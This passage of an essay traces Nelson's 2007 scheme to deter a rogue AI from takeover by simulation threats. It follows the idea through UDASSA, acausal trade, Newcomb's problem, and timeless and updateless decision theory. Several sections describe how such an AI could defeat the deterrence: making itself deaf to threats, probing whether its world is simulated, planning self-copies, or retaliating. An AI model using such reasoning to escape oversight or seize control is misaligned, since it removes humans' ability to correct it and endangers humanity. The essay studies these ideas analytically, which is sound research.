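In a footnote, Nelson compares his model to UDASSA, an idea built on Wei Dai's work. Hal Finney, who named the idea, explains its two parts, the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption, in *Summary of UDASSA*. Under the universal distribution, the weight of a piece of information is the probability that a general-purpose computer would output it when given a random program. This is roughly 1/2 raised to the power of the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The absolute self-selection assumption applies the self-sampling assumption to moments of experience instead of whole observers, and Finney treats moments with more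 weight as more likely.

Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from programs in which one part creates a universe and another picks out the observer, and Nelson's programs have the same structure. Elga's same-world condition is no longer an obstacle, because each program specifies both a world and a place in it.

Bostrom's formula counts every observer equally, so a thousand copies outweigh one original by a thousand to one. UDASSA instead gives less weight to observers that are harder to find. Suppose it takes 20 bits to locate the original, and 40 bits to locate any one of a thousand copies because they are hidden among other computations. Each copy then has about a millionth of the original's weight, and all thousand together have about a thousandth. The number of copies still matters, as Finney points out, because a random program is more likely to locate one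 of them if there are more. Making 1,024 equally hidden copies has the same effect as making a single copy 10 bits easier to find.

On the day he posted the draft, Nelson (2007) also posted *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* to the Everything List, a mailing list that Dai and Finney belonged to. He wrote that this kind of weighting might help solve the simulation argument, because it takes a longer program to find one particular simulation among all the computations of a galactic empire than to find you. The same reasoning counts against his own plan, because if RAI* is one of a thousand equally prominent computations in the friendly future, specifying which one takes about 10 bits, which is the whole allowance. The plan needs RAI* to have a short description, such as "the second powerful AI".

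Nelson's post also repeats an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a believer in UDASSA builds a unique arrow pointing at himself so that he is easier to find. Nelson saw this as a reason not to live by the theory, which seemed to demand "bizarre, self-destructive, and evil" acts. But an arrow pointing at RAI* might be useful to Alice's Friendly AI. Dai replied that it was unclear how much weight an arrow would add.

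It is hard to say whether the allowance of 10 bits is generous without actual program lengths. The universal distribution can't be computed exactly, although Finney thought approximations would be good enough. In the discussion of a later post, *dreams of aixi*, one participant claims that AIXI's reasoning implies we almost certainly live in a simulation if technical progress continues. Nelson had expected the same sort of weighting to weaken that conclusion.

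Dai had given up UDASSA by the time Nelson cited it. On 26 September, Dai (2007) objected in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that there are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own measure of program length, and no known reason to prefer one. Evidence usually makes this choice matter less by ruling out programs that predict badly. It can't do so in the coin puzzle, because AIXI-tl receives the same inputs whoever won. A different choice of computer could change the gap between the two explanations by more than 10 bits. AIXI-tl has a particular choice built in, which Bob would have made by accident.

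Dai's other objection, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), concerns what the copies want. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he supports your family if you are right. UDASSA gives 0 a probability of 0.91, because 91 of the 100 possible copies of you are where the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it was not 0, since his family would then get support in nine outcomes out of ten. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, replied that the problem would be different if you wanted only a selfish reward. AIXI-tl maximises only its own reward, so the objection does not affect Nelson's calculation, but an AI with goals in the outside world could reason as Dai did.

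### What Alice's plan requires

Nelson assumes that nothing can destroy a copy of an AI once it exists, though he admits that this isn't true in our world. The assumption probably simplifies the model because AIXI-tl's explanations exempt the inside of the machine from physics, so they have no good way to represent its destruction. It also means that when Alice's Friendly AI "shuts off" the copy, it can only be cutting off the copy's reward.

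The Friendly AI must also simulate the world well enough to give AIXI-tl the right inputs. If it can't compute how the surroundings would respond to an action by AIXI-tl, it must cut off all reward. Nelson wondered whether a cardboard box with the right inputs and outputs would be enough. In the comments under *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he describes a problem suggested by a reader's email: an AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to test whether its universe has limited resources.

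Nelson calls transparency essential. AIXI-tl must be able to keep predicting what Alice and her Friendly AI will do, because it assigns zero reward forever to any scenario it can't compute. If the Friendly AI is going to build a successor too complex for AIXI-tl to predict, both entries in the "Alice won" column become 0. Takeover is still worth 1 − *p*, but restraint is now worth only 0.999 × (1 − *p*), so AIXI-tl would choose takeover for any *p* below 1, even if it were 99% confident that Alice had won.

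This depends on how the rewards are set up. If they ran from −1 to 0, zero would be the best result, and Nelson expected AIXI-tl to seek out scenarios it couldn't compute. He therefore did not extend the transparency requirement to every unfriendly AI that weighs programs by length.

Transparency is hard to achieve because any computer that runs AIXI-tl must be at least as powerful as AIXI-tl. Nelson's exemption for the inside of the machine helps, since AIXI-tl then has to compute only its surroundings. But by 2012, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he had concluded that an AIXI-tl "cannot act constructively" if it knows of other computers at least as powerful as itself. Most good futures would contain such computers, so it would struggle to conceive of many of the futures where somebody might simulate it. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a related limit on machines that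 approximate AIXI. Such a machine is part of its environment and can't simulate all of it, so it can never confirm that a physical model of the world predicts correctly.

### Copies that the AI makes itself

On 2 October, in *AIXI Part 3, draft 0.1*, the draft about the happier copy, Nelson had described another way the plan could fail. If Bob won, AIXI could take over and then create a vast number of simulated AIXIs with the same observations as its own. The "Bob won" explanation of those observations would then be shorter, because it could locate any of these machines instead of one in particular. AIXI could therefore make it more probable that Bob had won by planning to copy itself.

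Suppose the two explanations start out equally long, so that AIXI gives Alice's victory a probability of one half. If the planned copies save 15 bits, that probability falls to about 0.00003 and takeover is the better choice. If they save only 5 bits, the threat still deters the AI. Elga's Dr. Evil had to install his extra brains in advance, whereas this AI relies on copies it only intends to make.

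Nelson withdrew the draft without explaining the error in detail, but AIXI weighs explanations by their length and by past observations, so its plans don't affect the weights. The objection may still apply to other agents. In his December list, Nelson attributes self-copying to an AI that uses something like evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what one would learn from finding out that one was going to do it. Such an AI would treat better odds that Bob won as a reason to make the copies.

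### Other kinds of AI

In a comment under the October draft, Peter de Blanc called the model "technically sound as far as it goes". He pointed out that Bob might build many different unfriendly AIs. He thought this was fine as long as each AI considered itself about as likely to have been created by a Friendly AI as by humans. Alice's Friendly AI could try to arrange this by choosing at random which AI to simulate, giving each the same probability as Bob had of building it by mistake, but it would need to know a great deal about Bob.

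The 10-bit allowance applies only to an AI that weighs explanations by length, but the payoff comparison is more general. Any AI that maximises expected reward and faces payoffs like those in the table will hold back if its credence that it is in the simulation exceeds the share of reward it would lose by holding back. Nelson's draft gives no reason to expect that credence to be high enough in an AI of another design.

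An AI that takes simulations seriously may also be open to influence from people other than Alice. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses the worry that whoever runs simulations could manipulate a predictor that weighs programs by length. It describes moving some way towards the view that this is an attack. The earlier view was that it was not really one, because if such a predictor expected interference from simulators, we should expect it too.

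Nelson had a different plan for an AI that can't conceive of being in a simulation. People could place it in a simulated environment and watch what it did, since it would have no reason to hide its hostility. For AIs between the two extremes, he thought both deterrence and testing might work, or neither might.

In a non-technical introduction of 5 November 2007, Nelson conceded that he and his readers would dismiss the deterrence argument as idiotic if somebody tried it on them, and asked whether an AI might accept it anyway. By 2012 he was treating the human reaction as possible evidence about AIs. He wrote that people never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to many or even all other powerful intelligences.

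## From the mailing lists to timeless and updateless decision theory

In the SL4 thread that followed Nelson's message of August 2007, a member called Norman Noman and several others turned his one-way deterrence into an exchange between the two AIs. Years later, a participant on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, wrote that Nelson's original fell a few steps short of making sense and that this version probably did, but left open whether the world really works that way.

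### An exchange in which nobody moves first

In Noman's version, friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another, and each spares what the other values. Without this exchange, humanity survives only if the Friendly AI comes first, and C gets finished only if the RAI does. With it, the Friendly AI also finishes C and the RAI leaves people alive, so both things happen whichever AI comes first. If the two futures are equally likely, the exchange raises each side's chance of getting what it wants from one half to nearly one, as judged before anyone knows which AI will exist. Nobody has to promise anything in 2007, because each AI acts on its own forecast of what the other would do. Later writers call this acausal trade because neither AI can affect the other.

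Mutual simulation could also give the friendly side a motive that Nelson's people of 2050 lacked. Suppose the RAI simulates the friendly future to check the other side's good faith. A Friendly AI in 2050 then can't rule out that it is in that simulation. If it is, refusing to calculate C would get real people killed in 2040. Nelson's proposal fails Selten's test only if everyone in 2050 knows which future they are in.

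A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a straight trade does not require the RAI to doubt that its world is real. The offer must be credible, and the RAI must consider results in unreachable futures real enough to trade for. An RAI that wants C finished only in its own surroundings would have no use for the trade, but Nelson's original scheme might still deter it, because those surroundings might be the simulation.

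The same commenter worried that a friendly civilisation would spend all its resources simulating the disasters it had escaped. Another participant listed things an RAI might want to calculate, including large Mersenne primes, the digits of pi and Euler's constant, and concluded that an RAI with any one of these goals had little chance of being in a simulation. The answer to both was to choose at random which RAIs to simulate, as Alice's Friendly AI could. Even a single simulation may then be enough, because each goal would be as rare among real AIs as among simulated ones.

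### Newcomb's problem

An AI that acts on a forecast of someone else's choice is in the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the problem, a predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of you. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if he predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose.

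Causal decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a causal reasoner takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, causal reasoners leave with $11,000 on average, and people who take only the opaque box leave with $990,000.

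The result changes if the predictor simulates you. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice does cause the real box to be full or empty. A causal reasoner who takes that possibility seriously, and cares what the real person gets, has a reason to take one box. Similarly, Nelson's RAI can be an ordinary causal reasoner and still hold back, provided it thinks it might be RAI*. The friendly side's commitment is harder to justify, because the people who must spend resources on the simulation know that no Rogue AI appeared. Unless they suspect that they are in a simulation themselves, they need some other theory to justify running it.

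### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky, who had founded SL4, argued in January 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that a rational person facing Newcomb's problem should walk away with the million dollars. He outlined a theory to support this on LessWrong in 2009 and set it out at length in a 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and causal decision theory both evaluate a choice by changing one point in a diagram of what depends on what and tracing the effects, but they change different points. Causal decision theory changes the act itself and cuts it off from its causes. LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* compares this to the view of free will on which a decision has no cause. Yudkowsky adds a point for the result of the agent's calculation and changes that instead. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 show the same answer although neither affects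 the other. Similarly, your choice and the predictor's forecast both depend on the result of your reasoning, so changing that result changes both, and you take one box.

In Nelson's story, an RAI that follows TDT chooses for itself and RAI* together, because both run the same calculation on the same inputs. But TDT does not clearly help the promise-keeper. A TDT agent still revises its beliefs when it learns something, and by 2050 the promise-keeper has learned that the Rogue AI's future did not happen.

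### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov isolated that difficulty in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 LessWrong post. You meet Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, and will never meet it again. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

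Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. Nesov rules out Schelling's commitment devices, since you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also assumes that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so hardly any other version of you collects the prize.

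According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential reasoners refuse to pay, and TDT's answer is undefined. In July 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know how the coin had landed, but had no good formal way to express this.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai supplied one a few weeks later in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dated 13 August 2009 in *Timeline of decision theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. A causal reasoner uses X to work out which world it is in and then picks the best act for that world. Dai's AI instead keeps the probabilities it had before receiving X, works out what would happen across all the possible worlds if S responded to X with each possible Y, and picks the best response.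 The theory soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai revised it in 2010. Suppose that somebody copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays both if one says A and the other says B. An AI that works out the best response to "1" separately from the best response to "2" has no way to coordinate them. In the revised version it chooses a complete plan, *f*, which assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a plan as

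EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(*f*, E) is the weight the AI gives to that history if it follows *f*. The AI finds the plan with the highest value before it looks at any input. When X arrives, it only has to look up what the plan prescribes for X.

In Nesov's game, the best plan includes paying after tails, so an updateless agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes this less formally as acting as if you were all your copies at once. Your decision then counts in both the heads world and the tails world, and learning which one you are in makes no difference.

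One participant in the 2009 discussion thought UDT rather vacuous. An agent that follows the plan it would have chosen at the start will obviously never regret that it didn't bind itself, but this doesn't explain how to choose the plan.

### Nelson's promise as a counterfactual mugging

Nelson's scenario puts the RAI in Omega's place. In the friendly future, people have to spend resources on a simulation that will do them no good. In the other future, the RAI spares humanity if it predicts that people in the friendly future would have run the simulation.

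The Open Promise has figures for both sides of this bargain. If the friendly future is worth 1 and destruction 0, value is proportional to resources, and the odds are even, then the expected value without the promise is 0.5. Spending .00001 of the friendly future's resources lowers its contribution from 0.5 to 0.499995. To break even, the other future must contribute 0.000005, which corresponds to a fall in the risk of destruction from 50% to 49.9995%, Nelson's example of a sufficient benefit. The RAI would need to refrain from destruction in only one case out of 100,000.

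This assumes that surviving alongside an RAI is worth as much as living in the friendly future. If the survivors kept only a hundredth of the resources, the RAI would have to give way in one case out of 1,000 for the simulation to be worth running. But people who own a galaxy might hardly miss a hundred-thousandth of it, so a lower success rate than the linear calculation requires could be enough.

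An updateless planner in 2050 would therefore run the simulation if the RAI's chance of giving way was above the break-even rate, even though no Rogue AI ever appeared. It would do so without any prior promise, much as an updateless player pays Omega without having signed a contract. This fits both Noman's version and the case on Nelson's 2012 list where a Friendly AI spends resources on deterrence unprompted.

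The answer depends on who else might be making offers. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 0.33. Nesov's defenders replied that the problem stipulates Omega's existence and that nobody has evidence for No-mega. An RAI can't rely on such a stipulation, and in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* Nelson lists the possibility that other simulation arguments completely overwhelm his in the AI's calculations.

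### Whether the theories came from Nelson's thread

The same people were present at several stages. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted on the Everything List from 1998 to 2010 and on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, a period that includes Nelson's SL4 thread. Bostrom had used SL4 too, announcing a new essay in a message that Wilson (2004) answered in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*.

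Nelson's draft of 21 October 2007 also came close to the later theories. In a note on future work, he wondered whether Alice could skip the detailed instructions and give her Friendly AI the goal of "using superrationality to maximize its own a-priori probability of existence". Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing on the assumption that equally rational people in your position will choose as you do. An AI that already exists has a reason to raise that probability only if it judges its acts from before the coin toss, as an updateless agent does.

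But Dai didn't mention Nelson when he explained where his theory came from. He wrote that he had tried to combine ideas discussed on LessWrong with a few of his own because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT any time soon. Dai's September 2007 objection to UDASSA looks like a closer forerunner than anything in Nelson's thread. In it, he chose the guess that would support his family in nine outcomes out of ten, so he was already judging a choice by its results across all outcomes and ignoring which copy he was likely to be.

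Others reached similar ideas independently of the lists. A comment under Nesov's post cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on the work of Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a case like counterfactual mugging. Von Korff also had a decision procedure under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the "smoking lesion" problem, where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky developed TDT around Newcomb's problem, which is much older than SL4. Nelson's thread and the two theories are therefore connected by shared people and problems, and there is no documented descent from one to the other.

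### An AI that makes itself deaf to threats

An RAI can use the same reasoning against Nelson. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter objected that it has an incentive to modify itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it cannot understand threats of this kind. When the Friendly AI simulates it, the modification will already be in place and the threat will be useless. The RAI thus takes over the first-mover advantage by acting first inside the simulation. The commenter called these reasons "Schellingian", and they resemble Schelling's example of a negotiator who makes himself unreachable.

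Nelson agreed that deterrence would fail if all AIs modified themselves to ignore threats from everyone, including agents they consider irrational, and if any deterrence simulation counted as a threat. He asked why anyone should believe either of these, and whether the commenter had a concrete definition of a threat in mind.

Another reply was that the humans might intend to go through with the punishment whether or not the AI had modified itself. A further commenter worked out what the RAI should then do. Let Pb be its estimate of the probability of finishing C if it converts the Earth into computing hardware, Pg the probability if it leaves the Earth alone, and Pn the probability that it is not in a simulation. A modified RAI ignores the promise and converts the Earth, so it finishes C only if it is real, with probability Pb × Pn. An unmodified one holds back and finishes C with probability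 Pg. Modification pays only if

Pb × Pn > Pg.

With Pb at 0.99 and Pg at 0.90, the RAI should modify itself only if it is more than about 91% sure that it is real. The commenter advised against building an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

An unmodified RAI that understood the promise and defied it would also finish C with probability Pb × Pn, so under these assumptions the modification gains it nothing over plain defiance. The modification helps only if it changes what the Friendly AI does. If the Friendly AI never simulates AIs that have made themselves deaf, such an AI can be certain that it is real, so Pn is 1 and the condition becomes Pb > Pg, which is true in Nelson's story. The Friendly AI can prevent this by simulating deaf AIs too. That wastes resources unless the policy discourages AIs from modifying themselves, and an RAI that foresees the policy might modify itself anyway,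 hoping the Friendly AI will foresee this and give up.

Updateless reasoning does not settle which side should yield. Judged before the outcome is known, the friendly side's best policy is to simulate every RAI, if that makes RAIs comply, while the RAI's best policy is to ignore threats, if that stops people from making them. Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI of this kind, which regards his deterrence as "coercion" and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating.

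Some people claim to have such a policy themselves. One LessWrong commenter would answer anybody who threatened to torture a simulated copy with "Bring on the torture!", because the copy would share the commenter's aims and gladly suffer for them. Another participant replied that this doesn't apply to the RAI, which would count C as finished even inside a simulation.

### Threat or offer

An AI that ignores threats may still accept trades, so the answer to Nelson's question about definitions matters. One way to answer it is to compare each outcome with what would have happened if the two sides had never dealt with each other. Without the promise, nobody in the friendly future would calculate C for the RAI's sake. If RAI* complies, C gets finished in the friendly future as well. If it doesn't, its keepers switch it off and C goes unfinished there, as it would have without the promise. By this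 measure Nelson was making an offer, while the Philosophy Defense Force was making a threat, because nobody would have tortured Dup without the Force.

Nelson's own wording, however, suggests a threat, since he wrote that he would "punish" RAI* by pulling the plug. RAI* may also see it as a threat if it compares its situation with what it believed a moment earlier, that it was about to take over the Earth. An RAI with a policy against coercion would need a rule for choosing between these comparisons, and neither TDT nor UDT provides an agreed one.

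Even when the deal is framed as an offer, the RAI may not find it worth accepting. Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI whose utility is proportional to the share of the cosmos it controls, and for which even a tiny change in behaviour carries some minimum loss or risk. At even odds, and if the friendly and unfriendly futures are equally rich, an offer of .00001 of the friendly future's resources is worth accepting only if the AI expects to lose less than .00001 of its own by sparing humanity. The Earth is a far smaller share of the cosmos than that, but the AI would refuse if leaving humans alive carried even a one in 50,000 risk of losing everything to them.

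### Where updatelessness stands

Dai has become less confident about his theory. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* reprints a proposal he made in January 2011 to fix some problems in the 2010 version, with a note that he is not very happy with it. In a 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track and that its main contribution might be the number of open problems it had exposed.

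Academic philosophers have mostly been unconvinced. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later presented a successor to TDT, functional decision theory, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to explain why he thought the theory was wrong and why it had struggled to gain acceptance among philosophers. One of his cases is a man who is already being blackmailed. Functional decision theory says he should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, since the man is being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. The same disagreement applies to Selten's test in 2050, when the promise-keeper can no longer choose to have been deterring anyone.

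Defenders answer that such objections misread the problems, as in the August 2025 LessWrong post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more conciliatory. It suggests that the recommendations would seem less absurd if people presented them as a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, rather than as a theory of rational choice.

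This would bring back precommitment, and it fits Nelson's original promise better than it fits Noman's exchange. A person who made the promise in 2007 and is still alive in 2050 has a past self to cooperate with, but a Friendly AI built in 2040 has no past self from 2007. Its obligation would have to come from its designers or from the people who ask it to run the simulation.
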